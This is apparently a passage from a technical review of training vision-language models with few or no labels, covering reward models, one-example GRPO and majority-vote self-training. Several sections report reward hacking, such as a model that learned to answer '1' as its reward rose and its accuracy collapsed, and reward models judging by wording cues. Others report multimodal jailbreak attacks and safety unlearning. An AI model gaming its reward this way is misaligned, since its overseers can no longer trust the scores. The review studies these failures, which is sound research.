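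### Selecting the text preferences

A preference about number sequences may teach a reward model little about judging image descriptions, so Wang and colleagues look for text pairs that would change the model in much the same way as the data in the next phase.

They first train a reward model briefly on 5,000 pairs. For each candidate pair $i$, they compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which that pair would move the model's parameters, and compress it to a vector $g_i$ of 8,192 numbers. They then compare it with the gradients of a set $S$ of 5,000 pairs from the next phase:

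$$c_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \text{OT}(g_i, g_j)$$

OT is the optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Pairs with the lowest $c_i$ enter the training set. Selection runs backward through the phases. It first chooses 10,000 caption pairs that resemble the image pairs, then 20,000 text pairs that resemble the chosen caption pairs.

The paper defines the distance as the sum of the transport plan's entries, which is normally the same for every pair, so Wang and colleagues presumably mean the plan's total cost. The gradients also depend on which answer is preferred, so the method needs labels for every candidate and saves no labeling. Wang and colleagues chose the sizes of 20,000 and 10,000 by comparing results on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Instruct, two of the tests on which they report RoVRM's gains, which may slightly inflate those gains.

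### Ranking answers and training a model

A reward model can improve answers without changing the VLM. In best-of-n sampling, the VLM writes several answers, here eight, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Wang and colleagues also used the reward model for reinforcement learning on 50,000 requests. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. All the reward models learned from the image pairs, and the second column gives the text and caption pairs added to them. The hallucination and coverage figures are percentages from AMBER.

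| Use of the reward model | Text and caption pairs | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.1 | 50.3 | 66.7 |
| Best of eight | None | 29.0 | 50.8 | 73.6 |
| Best of eight | All | 25.1 | 52.4 | 80.6 |
| Best of eight | Random selection | 26.9 | 51.7 | 77.2 |
| Best of eight | Selected (RoVRM) | 23.9 | 53.2 | 82.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 29.1 | 49.1 | 72.8 |
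| Reinforcement learning | All | 32.2 | 46.2 | 75.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Random selection | 24.3 | 48.7 | 74.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Selected (RoVRM) | 23.4 | 48.2 | 78.3 |

The selected text and caption pairs lowered the hallucination rate by more than five points in both best-of-eight sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-eight sampling also raised coverage, so its lower hallucination rate did not come from shorter or vaguer descriptions. Reinforcement learning reduced coverage by about two points.

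In reinforcement learning, using fewer text and caption pairs reduced hallucinations more than choosing the pairs carefully did. Using all the pairs gave a higher hallucination rate than using none. A random selection lowered the rate to 24.3%, and the optimal transport method lowered it by only another 0.9 points, which could be chance. Careful selection made a clearer difference on LLaVA-Bench and in best-of-eight sampling.

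The source of the text preferences matters too. With pairs from Helpful, a dataset of 44,000 human judgments, reinforcement learning gave a hallucination rate of 32.7%, worse than with no text preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that Helpful covers too narrow a range of preferences because it focuses on helpfulness.

Two people compared answers from the RoVRM version with those from the version without text preferences. For best-of-eight sampling, they preferred RoVRM's answer 60 times and the other version's 35 times, with 64 ties. For reinforcement learning, they preferred RoVRM's answer 69 times and the other version's 38 times, with 52 ties.

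The three phases also work with DPO. Plain DPO on the image pairs reached a hallucination rate of 22.2%, slightly better than reinforcement learning with RoVRM. Adding the text and caption phases lowered it to 17.6%, with coverage of 50.7%. OPA-DPO, which trains on corrections of the model's own answers, reached 11.6% with only 4,800 examples, but its coverage was lower, at 47.9%. For someone who mainly wants fewer hallucinations, such corrections seem a better use of a small budget than text preferences.

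### Reducing the image data

Wang and colleagues repeated the third phase with zero to 40,000 image pairs. With 5,000, RoVRM performed about as well on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench as a reward model trained on all 83,000 image pairs but no text preferences. The results were worse with no image pairs, especially in reinforcement learning.

This is the paper's main evidence that text can replace image labels, but the image pairs may have been redundant. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different amounts of VLFeedback, a dataset of image preferences judged by GPT-4V, without adding text preferences. Cutting the data from 79,000 requests to 3,000 lowered accuracy on new VLFeedback pairs only from 87.1% to 86.3%, and average accuracy on two other datasets from 79.3% to 78.8%. Each request has four answers, so 3,000 requests still provide up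 to 18,000 pairs, but a reward model may need far fewer than 83,000 image pairs even without text preferences.

### Reward models that ignore the image

A reward model that learns largely from text may score answers by their wording and make little use of the image. Li and colleagues found that this happens even when all the training pairs include images. They trained a reward model based on InternVL2-8B for each of three datasets and tested each model on all three. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the chosen answer higher.

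| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on new pairs from the training dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. The model trained on POVID got every new POVID pair right but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The errors injected into POVID's rejected answers often come with descriptions the question did not ask for, so a model can recognize the rejected answer by its irrelevant detail without checking the picture.

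To test this explanation, Li and colleagues removed the images. Reward models trained and tested on text alone were on average only 1.2 points less accurate on familiar data. On the RLHF-V dataset, such a model scored the corrected answer higher in 85.5% of pairs. This is surprising because the two answers differ only where an annotator changed something. Length explains part of the result, since the corrected answer was longer in 68% of pairs, but balancing the lengths lowered accuracy only slightly. The model may also have learned which kinds of statement VLMs often get wrong. That would help it predict the label, but not determine whether a statement is true of a particular image.

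Li and colleagues then split the unfamiliar test pairs by whether the text-only models had ordered them correctly. The reward models with access to images were 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only models got wrong. Some gap is expected because certain pairs are hard for any model, but its size suggests that both kinds of model rely on much the same clues. Standards may also differ between the datasets, which would explain part of the loss on unfamiliar data.

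Their remedy trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the main model's loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the text-only model's, the pair's weight in the main model's training is

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

If the main model's loss is 0.4, a pair that the text-only model gets wrong, with a loss of 1.2, has a weight of 0.75. A pair that is easy for the text-only model, with a loss of 0.1, has a weight of 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs for which the wording alone is not enough. Without new labels, this raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%, recovering almost half of the lost accuracy, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

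Reweighting also helped when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. On MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without this selection. Using a standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while using the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

Li and colleagues did not test RoVRM. Its best-of-eight results suggest that it uses the image, because a model that judged only the wording could not easily pick answers that name more of the objects present and contain fewer hallucinations. Removing the images and measuring how far its accuracy falls would test this more directly.

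General reward benchmarks are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), two reward models trained on separate halves of the same data tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

### Safety training on text alone

Safety training seemed to transfer almost completely from text to images in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024). The paper used textual unlearning, which trained only the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, and only on text. The training made harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, while a penalty kept answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's.

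On two sets of attacks that combine images and text, the share of harmful answers fell from 75.7% to 7.5% and from 37.5% to 1.8%. Accuracy on VQAv2 did not fall. Unlearning with images and text lowered the rates only to 28.5% and 21.0% and took more than six times as long. But the harmful examples for that training all came from a small set of pictures of written requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on a more varied set of image attacks lowered the rates to 7.9% and 6.8%, so the variety of the examples probably mattered more than whether they included images.

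Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found another reason why text training succeeds. In the four safety tests they examined, the text of nearly every harmful request revealed the danger, and the harm depended on the image in less than 1% of cases. They built a new test of 2,241 requests with harmless wording. One is a question about getting fast results with "this equipment", accompanied by a picture of drugs and syringes.

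On this test, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to 6.6% of requests before safety training. Fine-tuning on text raised this to 14.0%, fine-tuning on images and text to 21.3%, and reinforcement learning with image preferences to 35.5%. A variant of textual unlearning reached only 11.7%. Hu and colleagues also found that the original method could badly damage the model. When trained with their version of it, the model scored zero on two tests of general ability, where it often repeated itself.

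Text training worked much better on the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B, raising the share of safe responses from 13.8% to 67.4%, compared with 78.4% for training on images and text. Most of these safe responses were answers with a warning rather than refusals. The model may also have learned to warn users about harmless requests, which the test doesn't include.

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) later tested textual unlearning on three VLM designs. It again found strong transfer to images, but the transfer was shallow, and new kinds of pictures containing written requests brought back some of the harmful behavior.

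### What transfers from text

Text preferences can teach a model standards that apply to the words of a request and an answer, such as whether the answer is helpful or whether the request is openly dangerous. Such standards cover a large part of what current tests measure. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that reward models trained on some text-only datasets did as well on multimodal benchmarks as models trained on an image preference dataset. Transfer from images to text was weaker, since models trained only on image preferences did worse on text benchmarks than models trained on almost any text dataset.

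A model cannot learn from text alone to check a statement against a picture, or to notice that a harmless question becomes dangerous when paired with a particular image. It may already have some of this ability from pretraining, which could explain why safety training on text helped Qwen2-VL-7B so much more than LLaVA-1.5-7B. Otherwise it has to learn this from examples with images, and these help only if the label cannot be guessed from the wording alone.

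## Satellite images: reinforcement learning from 1 to 128 examples

When a rule can score the answers, a model can learn a lot from a single labeled image. Köksal and Alatan (2025), in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*, tested this on satellite images, which most people cannot describe accurately. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, with GRPO on sets of 1 to 128 examples and reported large gains from just one example.

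The examples came from VHM-Instruct, an existing collection of satellite images with questions and short answers. Of the 2,000 drawn at random, 637 ask for the type of scene, 520 ask a question about the image, and 843 ask for a box around a named object, a task called visual grounding. The smaller sets are random samples of these 2,000.

### How one example can last for 1,000 steps

In SFT, the model soon learns to reproduce the one answer that a single example provides. In GRPO, the model writes its own answers at every step, so it keeps getting new answers to learn from even though the question stays the same. Köksal and Alatan copied their single example 128 times to fill a batch and sampled four answers per copy, which gave 512 new answers per step and about half a million in 1,000 steps.

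These answers teach the model something only while their rewards differ. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$ and only correctness counts. A group of four answers then contains both right and wrong ones with probability

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 87.5%, so 112 of the 128 groups are useful. At $p = 0.99$ it is 3.9%, or about five groups.

The idea came from a text-only experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. To encourage varied answers, they added an entropy term to the loss. The variety causes occasional mistakes, so the model can keep learning from an example it has practically solved. Köksal and Alatan left this term out, so an example probably stopped being useful sooner in their experiment.

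### The rewards

The format reward is one point if an answer places its reasoning between one pair of markers and its final answer between another, regardless of content. For scene classification and question answering, the accuracy reward is one point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise.

For grounding, the accuracy reward depends on how well the predicted box $P$ overlaps the true box $T$. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

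$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}, \qquad R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if IoU} < 0.4 \\ \text{IoU} & \text{if } 0.4 \le \text{IoU} < 0.7 \\ 1 & \text{if IoU} \ge 0.7 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the true and predicted boxes are both squares 100 pixels wide. If the prediction is 10 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.82 and the reward is 1. At 20 pixels, both are 0.67. At 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33 and the reward is 0.

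Köksal and Alatan write that they chose these cut-offs because they had found them more stable and balanced in their previous paper, *TinyRS-R1* (2025). But in that paper, IoU without cut-offs did slightly better on three of the four kinds of test, including grounding, and they called it the best choice overall. The differences were at most two points, so the choice probably mattered little.

### Results on four kinds of test

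The table shows the main results in percent. The classification and question-answering scores are averages over five tests each. Grounding is the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. General knowledge is the score on LHRS-Bench, whose questions about satellite imagery resemble none of the training examples. The second column gives the training step with the best results.

| Training examples | Step | Classification | Question answering | Grounding | General knowledge |
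|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8 | 33.1 | 9.5 | 52.6 |
| 1 question | 1,300 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 18.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 classification | 100 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 29.2 | 54.3 |
| 1 grounding | 700 | 76.8 | 58.2 | 8.5 | 49.3 |
| 128 mixed | 1,600 | 63.8 | 63.9 | 51.7 | 60.0 |
| 2,000 mixed | 1,300 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 61.8 | 55.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, models trained on 128 examples match or exceed models trained on thousands, but this is true only on tests of general knowledge. On the other three kinds of test, the model trained on 128 examples scored 7 to 10 points lower than the one trained on 2,000.

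The study did not test SFT, so it cannot show whether imitating the same 128 short answers would have worked as well. In *TinyRS-R1*, SFT on about 100,000 VHM examples brought the same small model to 80.0% in classification, 83.3% in question answering and 67.7% in grounding. Someone who already has that many labels would get much better results by using them.

### What a single example changed

The strangest result in the table is the 76.8% classification score after training on one grounding example. That example included no scene type, yet the model beat the one trained on 2,000 examples, 637 of which were about scene types. One box around one object cannot have taught the model to distinguish dozens of kinds of landscape, so it must have already recognized many of them, and training somehow made it better at giving the answer.

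Meanwhile, its grounding score fell by a point. Köksal and Alatan describe this as overfitting that affects only the kind of task the example came from. A plausible explanation is that the same coordinates always earn the full reward when there is only one image, so the model can learn to repeat them without using the image. Two images usually need different boxes, and with two grounding examples the grounding score rose to 35.4%, although classification reached only 61.2%. Köksal and Alatan did not publish the boxes predicted by the model trained on one example, which would show whether it kept giving the same one.

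Training on the single classification example had a similar effect. The example came from METER-ML, one of the five classification datasets, and accuracy on that dataset fell from 42.8% to 21.1%. The model may have learned to favor the one class name that had earned a reward. The same training raised the grounding score from 9.5% to 29.2%, even though the example included no bounding boxes.

Köksal and Alatan write that this overfitting disappears with two, four or eight examples, but their METER-ML results contradict this. Accuracy was 20.7% after training on one question and one classification example, and 17.5% after two of each. Every set of up to 32 examples that included classification lowered the METER-ML score, while every set without classification raised it. Mixed sets did not raise the score above that of the untrained model until they had 64 examples.

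The results also depend on chance. The study reports one random draw for each kind of set, and going from one grounding example to two changed the classification score by 16 points. A different single image might have given a quite different result, so the 76.8% is no reason to prefer grounding examples for classification.

### How much of the gain is answer format

All five question-answering tests offer two possible answers, such as yes or no, or rural or urban. Random guessing would score about 50%, but the untrained model scored between 16.0%, on the rural-or-urban test, and 44.6%.

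This suggests that many of the model's answers were marked wrong because of their format. If half of the answers that the scoring program could read were right, the program could read only about a third of all its answers. Köksal and Alatan also mention that before training, the model rarely followed the prompt's instruction to write out its reasoning first. So part of the apparent improvement in understanding satellite images probably comes from the model learning to answer in the expected format, though the paper does not draw this inference.

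*TinyRS-R1* reports that the untrained Qwen2-VL-2B scored 62.9% in question answering and 59.8% in classification, compared with 33.1% and 48.8% on the same benchmarks in the later study. Measured against the higher baseline, training on 128 examples improved question answering by one point and classification by four, and training on the single question example improved neither. This comparison is only rough because the prompts and settings may differ between the papers. The large gain in grounding is more reliable because the untrained model scored below 10% in both papers.

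Asking a baseline model for written reasoning can lower its accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, told the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason between markers before answering, and its accuracy at identifying aircraft fell from 55.5% to 47.6%. After reinforcement learning, the same instruction helped. Requiring both models to reason first therefore puts the untrained one at a disadvantage it would not have in normal use.

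Results with a larger model also fit this explanation. The untrained Qwen2-VL-7B scored 61.2% in question answering, above chance, and training on a small set raised the score by only 7.5 points, compared with 32.7 for the 2B model. The 7B model's classification score fell by one point. But it gained 25.9 points in grounding and 10.2 in general knowledge, more than the smaller model did, so few-example training did not help the larger model less on every task.

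It is unclear how many examples that comparison used. The paper gives 16, but the 2B model's scores are identical to the main table's scores for 8 examples, not 16. The same problem affects a test of prompts, in which a long, detailed prompt lowered the classification score from 56.3% to 38.2%, below the untrained model's score with the short prompt.

Köksal and Alatan did not report a simple control, which would be to train on one image with the format reward alone. Another check, which needs no training, is to rescore stored answers with a program that recognizes an answer wherever the model states it. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this for language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. For four such pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, almost none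 did, so the share has to be measured for each model.

### Choosing the checkpoint with test labels

Köksal and Alatan tested every saved checkpoint and reported the best one, so even a run with "one example" used the labels of all the benchmarks to decide when to stop.

This matters more here than in most experiments because the best step varied so much. It was 100 for the single classification example, 700 for the grounding example and 1,300 for the question. Five of the 14 runs did best at step 100, although training went on for at least 1,000 steps. Someone with only one labeled image would have no validation set to tell them whether to stop after 100 steps or 1,300, so they would need a lucky guess to match the published scores.

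A fair test would fix the number of training steps in advance or choose it using validation images. Even 100 validation images would be a hundred times the single training example in the headline result, though still few compared with the usual training sets. Reporting the scores at the last step would also help, because it would show how much a wrong guess about the number of steps lowers them.

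### The text-only result behind it

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a language model for mathematics, on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. To find good single examples, they first trained on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the model's success on each varied over time. They also selected checkpoints by average benchmark score. The experiment therefore used far more than one label, although many of the other problems they tried individually also brought gains of around 30 points.

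The paper's own control experiments show that most of the gain did not depend on the problem's answer. Training on one of the best examples, a problem about the wind pressure on a sail, raised accuracy to 72.8%. Rewarding the model for any final answer in readable form, right or wrong, raised it to 65.4%, achieving 80% of that gain. Setting the "correct" answer to 929,725, which the model had practically no chance of giving, still raised accuracy to 64.4%, apparently because of the entropy term.

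Format here covers more than where the answer appears. When a second language model searched the whole text for the correct answer, the untrained model's score was almost the same, at 35.8%. The untrained model repeated itself at the end of up to about 40% of its answers and may never have reached a result in those. Training that stops this repetition makes the model more useful but doesn't teach it mathematics.

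Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) also questioned the baseline scores. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and argued that most of them had underestimated their untrained models. Wang, Yang and colleagues reported that training on one example raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 51.0% to 79.2%, but other groups had measured about 64% without any training. From that baseline, the gain would be about 15 points instead of 28. A reader pointed out in the comments that a better test setup might raise the trained model's score as well. Both models would have to be tested in the same improved setup to settle the size of the gain.

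MATH500 may also be a poor test for Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems word for word from the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Random rewards improved the Qwen model by 21.4 points, not far below the 29.1 from correct rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards again improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama or made it worse. The satellite tests use public datasets that Qwen2-VL might have seen in pretraining, and Köksal and Alatan did not check whether it had.

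Memorized test questions are probably not the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that one example also helped on some logic tasks where it found no sign of memorization, but only if the model could often solve them before training. On a set of synthetic puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B rarely solved before training, its score went from 1.5% to 0.8% after training on one example, and to 42.6% after training on the full set. Llama-3.1-8B gained six points on MATH500 from full training and nothing from one selected example.

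The satellite results follow a similar pattern. Question answering reached 65.8% with 8 examples and was no higher with 128. Grounding, the untrained model's weakest task, kept improving with more examples, from 31.8% with 16 to 39.2% with 32, 47.3% with 64 and 51.7% with 128.

### Visual-RFT: one image per class

*Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also trained Qwen2-VL-2B with GRPO on few images, and compared this with SFT. It used four datasets, of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars. Its "one-shot" setting has one image per class, or 37 to 196 labeled images per dataset. Together, these labels include every class in the test, while the label of a single satellite image can include only one.

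With one image per class, average accuracy rose from 56.0% to 80.3% with GRPO and fell to 51.7% with SFT. The effect of SFT varied widely, with accuracy rising from 45.9% to 65.3% on aircraft but falling from 56.8% to about 30% on cars. GRPO raised accuracy on cars to 93.8%. One photograph of each of 196 car models could hardly teach that much, so Qwen2-VL-2B was probably able to recognize most of the cars before this training.

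The results with more images support this reading. Increasing the number of images per class from 1 to 16 raised the GRPO result by only 5 points, to 85.3%, and the SFT result by 12 points, to 64.0%. The reward again includes a point for the required format, so part of the first jump may have the same cause as in the satellite study.

The object detection results are harder to explain by the form of a class name. Liu and colleagues trained the model to draw boxes around objects from 65 categories and tested it on 15 others. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines finding the objects with placing the boxes accurately, rose from 9.8 to 31.3. An extended version, *Visual-RFT++* (2026), reports a rise from 9.6 to 27.9 and the same one-shot classification gain. The model had no training boxes for the 15 new categories, so it must have combined what it already knew about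 these objects with a general skill at drawing boxes. Learning that skill took a much larger training set than one image per category.

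## Training on images without human labels

Visual-RFT needs a correct answer for every training image. Several groups have tried to train without new answers, using signals from the model itself or from another open model. SeVa compares a model's answers to a clear image and a damaged copy, RLAIF-V has a model check each claim in an answer, and MM-UPT rewards the answer that a model gives most often. All of these methods still depend on supervision, because they start from models that had already learned from many labels, and some also reuse existing labels during training.

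### Answers to a damaged image

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, built preference pairs without a judge. In their method, SeVa, a model answers the same question twice, once with the original image and once with a distorted copy. SeVa uses the first answer as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. It drops pairs with identical answers and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO, using the original image.

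If noise makes the price on a photographed gas station sign unreadable, the model will probably give a plausible price anyway. This is useful as a rejected answer because it is a mistake the model itself makes when an image is unclear, unlike the errors injected in POVID. The same model also generates the preferred answer, so the two should differ little in style.

The distortion has to be moderate. Flipping the images raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, the test of mixed visual skills, from 30.5 to 33.7. Moderate noise raised it to 37.2, and heavy noise only to 34.6. A weak distortion often leaves the answer as good as before, while a strong one produces errors that are too easy to tell apart from the chosen answer. (Another method, bias-driven hallucination sampling, also gets its rejected answers by limiting what the model sees.)

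SeVa does not check whether the chosen answer is right, so if the model misreads a sign even in the clear photograph, SeVa trains it to prefer the misreading. The method can teach a model to rely more on the image, but it cannot correct the model's mistakes in reading it.

The main experiment started from 16,000 image-question pairs about text in photographs and on book covers. About half yielded identical answers, and dropping these left roughly 8,000 preference pairs. Training on them raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on LLaVA-Bench from 63.4 to 72.2 and also improved its score on MM-Vet. GPT-4 grades both tests, and the trained model's answers were longer, which may have raised its scores. Scores on other tests changed much less. MMBench rose from 64.3 to 65.6 and POPE from 85.9 to 86.7, while GQA fell from 62.0 to 60.7.

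The images and questions came from LLaVA's own instruction data, so LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on the correct answers. Its answers to the clear images were probably better than they would be on new photographs. Zhu and colleagues tried questions from five datasets, but all five belong to the same collection. SeVa would have to be tested on images the model has never seen to show that it works without those labels.

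### Checking answers claim by claim

RLAIF-V does use a judge, but gives it an easier task than grading a whole answer. Yu and colleagues first sample several answers to the same request, changing only the random seed. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open VLM then answers these questions from the image. The score of an answer $y$ is

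$$S(y) = -\,\big|\{c \in y : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\}\big|$$

where $c$ is a claim and $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the judge gives to the two replies. An answer with one rejected claim scores −1 and is preferred to one with three, which scores −3. The team keeps at most two pairs per request and trains with DPO.

The score counts only errors, so short answers have an advantage. To limit this, the team removes pairs whose chosen answer is too short, until chosen and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average.

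When LLaVA-NeXT-34B split answers into claims and checked each one, people agreed that the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one in 96.7% of pairs, compared with 66.7% when it graded whole answers. Before training, 54.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench descriptions contained a false object. Training on pairs from whole-answer grades reduced this to 53.1%, while training on pairs from claim-by-claim checks reduced it to 20.6%.

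The full method runs for four rounds, each with 4,000 requests and fresh answers from the latest version of the model, for a total of 16,000 requests and up to 32,000 pairs. The machine judge would have to answer many more questions than that, 1.28 million if the model wrote ten answers per request with eight claims each. Collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 6 hours for training.

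After four rounds, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned a false object in 10.5% of descriptions, compared with 12.6% for its judge. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 44.5% of its MHumanEval answers, down from 67.1%. A model can apparently learn to write more accurately than its judge, because checking one claim is easier than writing a whole description without errors. OPA-DPO later did better on AMBER.

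The team also let OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, judge its own answers. Its hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench and from 52.7% to 35.6% on MHumanEval. This is the best evidence here that a model can reduce its own hallucinations without a stronger judge. However, OmniLMM was already much better than LLaVA-1.5, and its judgments were less reliable than LLaVA-NeXT's, with 90.0% agreement.

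SIMA, introduced in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also has a model judge its own answers, but gives it a reference answer to compare them with. LLaVA-1.5-7B generated two answers to each of 17,000 requests from LLaVA's instruction data, then picked the one that better matched the reference in its objects, relationships and attributes. After training on these choices, the share of its descriptions with a false object fell from 50.8% to 40.9%.

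The paper describes SIMA as needing no external models or data, and argues that using the reference answers is reasonable because LLaVA had already trained on them. SIMA needs no new data, but it still needs 17,000 reference answers and could not run on unlabeled images. The reference answers worked better as a guide for the judge than as training examples. Using them directly as the chosen answers in DPO lowered the rate only to 47.3%, which fits the evidence that models learn more from answers they would give themselves.

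### When a majority vote is right

For questions with a short answer, a model can do without a judge by answering several times and treating the most common answer as correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of $n$ independent samples is right with probability $p$. For odd $n$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

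A model that is right 60% of the time gets a correct majority about 68% of the time with five samples and about 85% of the time with 25. If the model is right only 40% of the time, taking 25 samples instead of five lowers the chance of a correct majority from about 32% to about 15%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the vote, which are chance variation and a model whose most probable answer is wrong. Taking more samples removes the chance variation, but it also makes the vote settle more reliably on the most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong.

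The calculation is too optimistic for real models because their samples are not independent. Unlike judgments from five different people, all five samples come from the same network and image features. If the image encoder misses a small object, it misses it in every sample. The model's accuracy therefore varies from question to question, which an average of 60% can hide.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average accuracy of 60%. A majority vote over five answers is right on 99% of the easy questions but only 16% of the hard ones. That averages about 58%, so voting makes the labels slightly less accurate than single answers.

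Majority voting can tolerate lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time and scatters its other answers over seven wrong numbers, the right number still usually wins the vote. It usually loses if 40% of the model's answers share one mistake, such as reading a diameter as a radius.

### MM-UPT beside training with true answers

In *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to set the reward. Their method, MM-UPT, samples a group of answers, gives one point to each answer that matches the most common one and zero to the rest, and then applies ordinary GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of visual mathematics problems with the answers hidden. The model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 49.5% to between 51.2% and 53.2%.

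Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the same two kinds of reward in *When Models Judge Themselves*, using three of the same tests and two others. The table gives the gain over the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percentage points.

| Training problems | True answers (Wei) | Majority votes (Wei) | True answers (Wu) | Majority votes (Wu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 3.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| GeoQA | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
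| MMR1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

MM-UPT reports that voting achieved about four fifths of the average gain from true answers, but the later comparison, by another group, found about two fifths. Voting helped in all six cases, but only MM-UPT's own results support the claim that it rivals training with labels.

MM-UPT also worked when the model wrote its own questions about the images. Training on these questions raised the average to between 52.2% and 52.7%, slightly better than training on the original problems for two datasets and worse for the third.

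Training with majority votes on ThinkLite-11K, which contains problems that the model rarely solves, lowered the average from 49.5% to 44.1%. Wei and colleagues recommend training on labeled data first and using votes only once a model is reasonably competent.

Results outside mathematics are mixed. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize harmful memes in the same order, first with labels and then on unlabeled memes with votes. After the second stage, macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, rose by 1.5 points for Arabic propaganda and fell by 1.0 for English hate speech. They suspect that the unlabeled English memes were too different from the test memes because they came from several datasets.

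### How repeated training hardens errors

Suppose a model answers a geometry problem five times, giving 12 three times and the correct 15 twice. If GRPO rewards answers that match the correct one, each 15 gets an advantage of +1.22 and each 12 gets −0.82. If it rewards answers that match the majority vote instead, each 12 gets +0.82 and each 15 gets −1.22, so training makes the correct answer less likely.

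The next vote is then more lopsided. Once the model answers 12 every time, the advantages are all zero, so further voting cannot move it back to 15. A correct majority becomes fixed in the same way, which is why the method helps when the first votes are mostly right.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied this process in text-only models. They found that rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers all strengthen what it already prefers. Accuracy rose and then fell with every such method they tried, and only the timing of the decline differed.

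This failure does not show up in the reward. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, a 2026 paper on text-only models, a small Qwen model trained on majority votes learned to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of questions whose correct answer was 1.

Small training sets seem to be safer. He, Zuo and colleagues report that models avoided collapse on small datasets even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also found that collapse grows with the number of training problems, and attributes this to updates on one problem changing the answers to others. With few problems, a shared error such as answering "1" has less opportunity to build up. Both studies used text-only models, so it is unclear how small an image set would have to be to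 avoid collapse.

### VisPlay: the model also writes the questions

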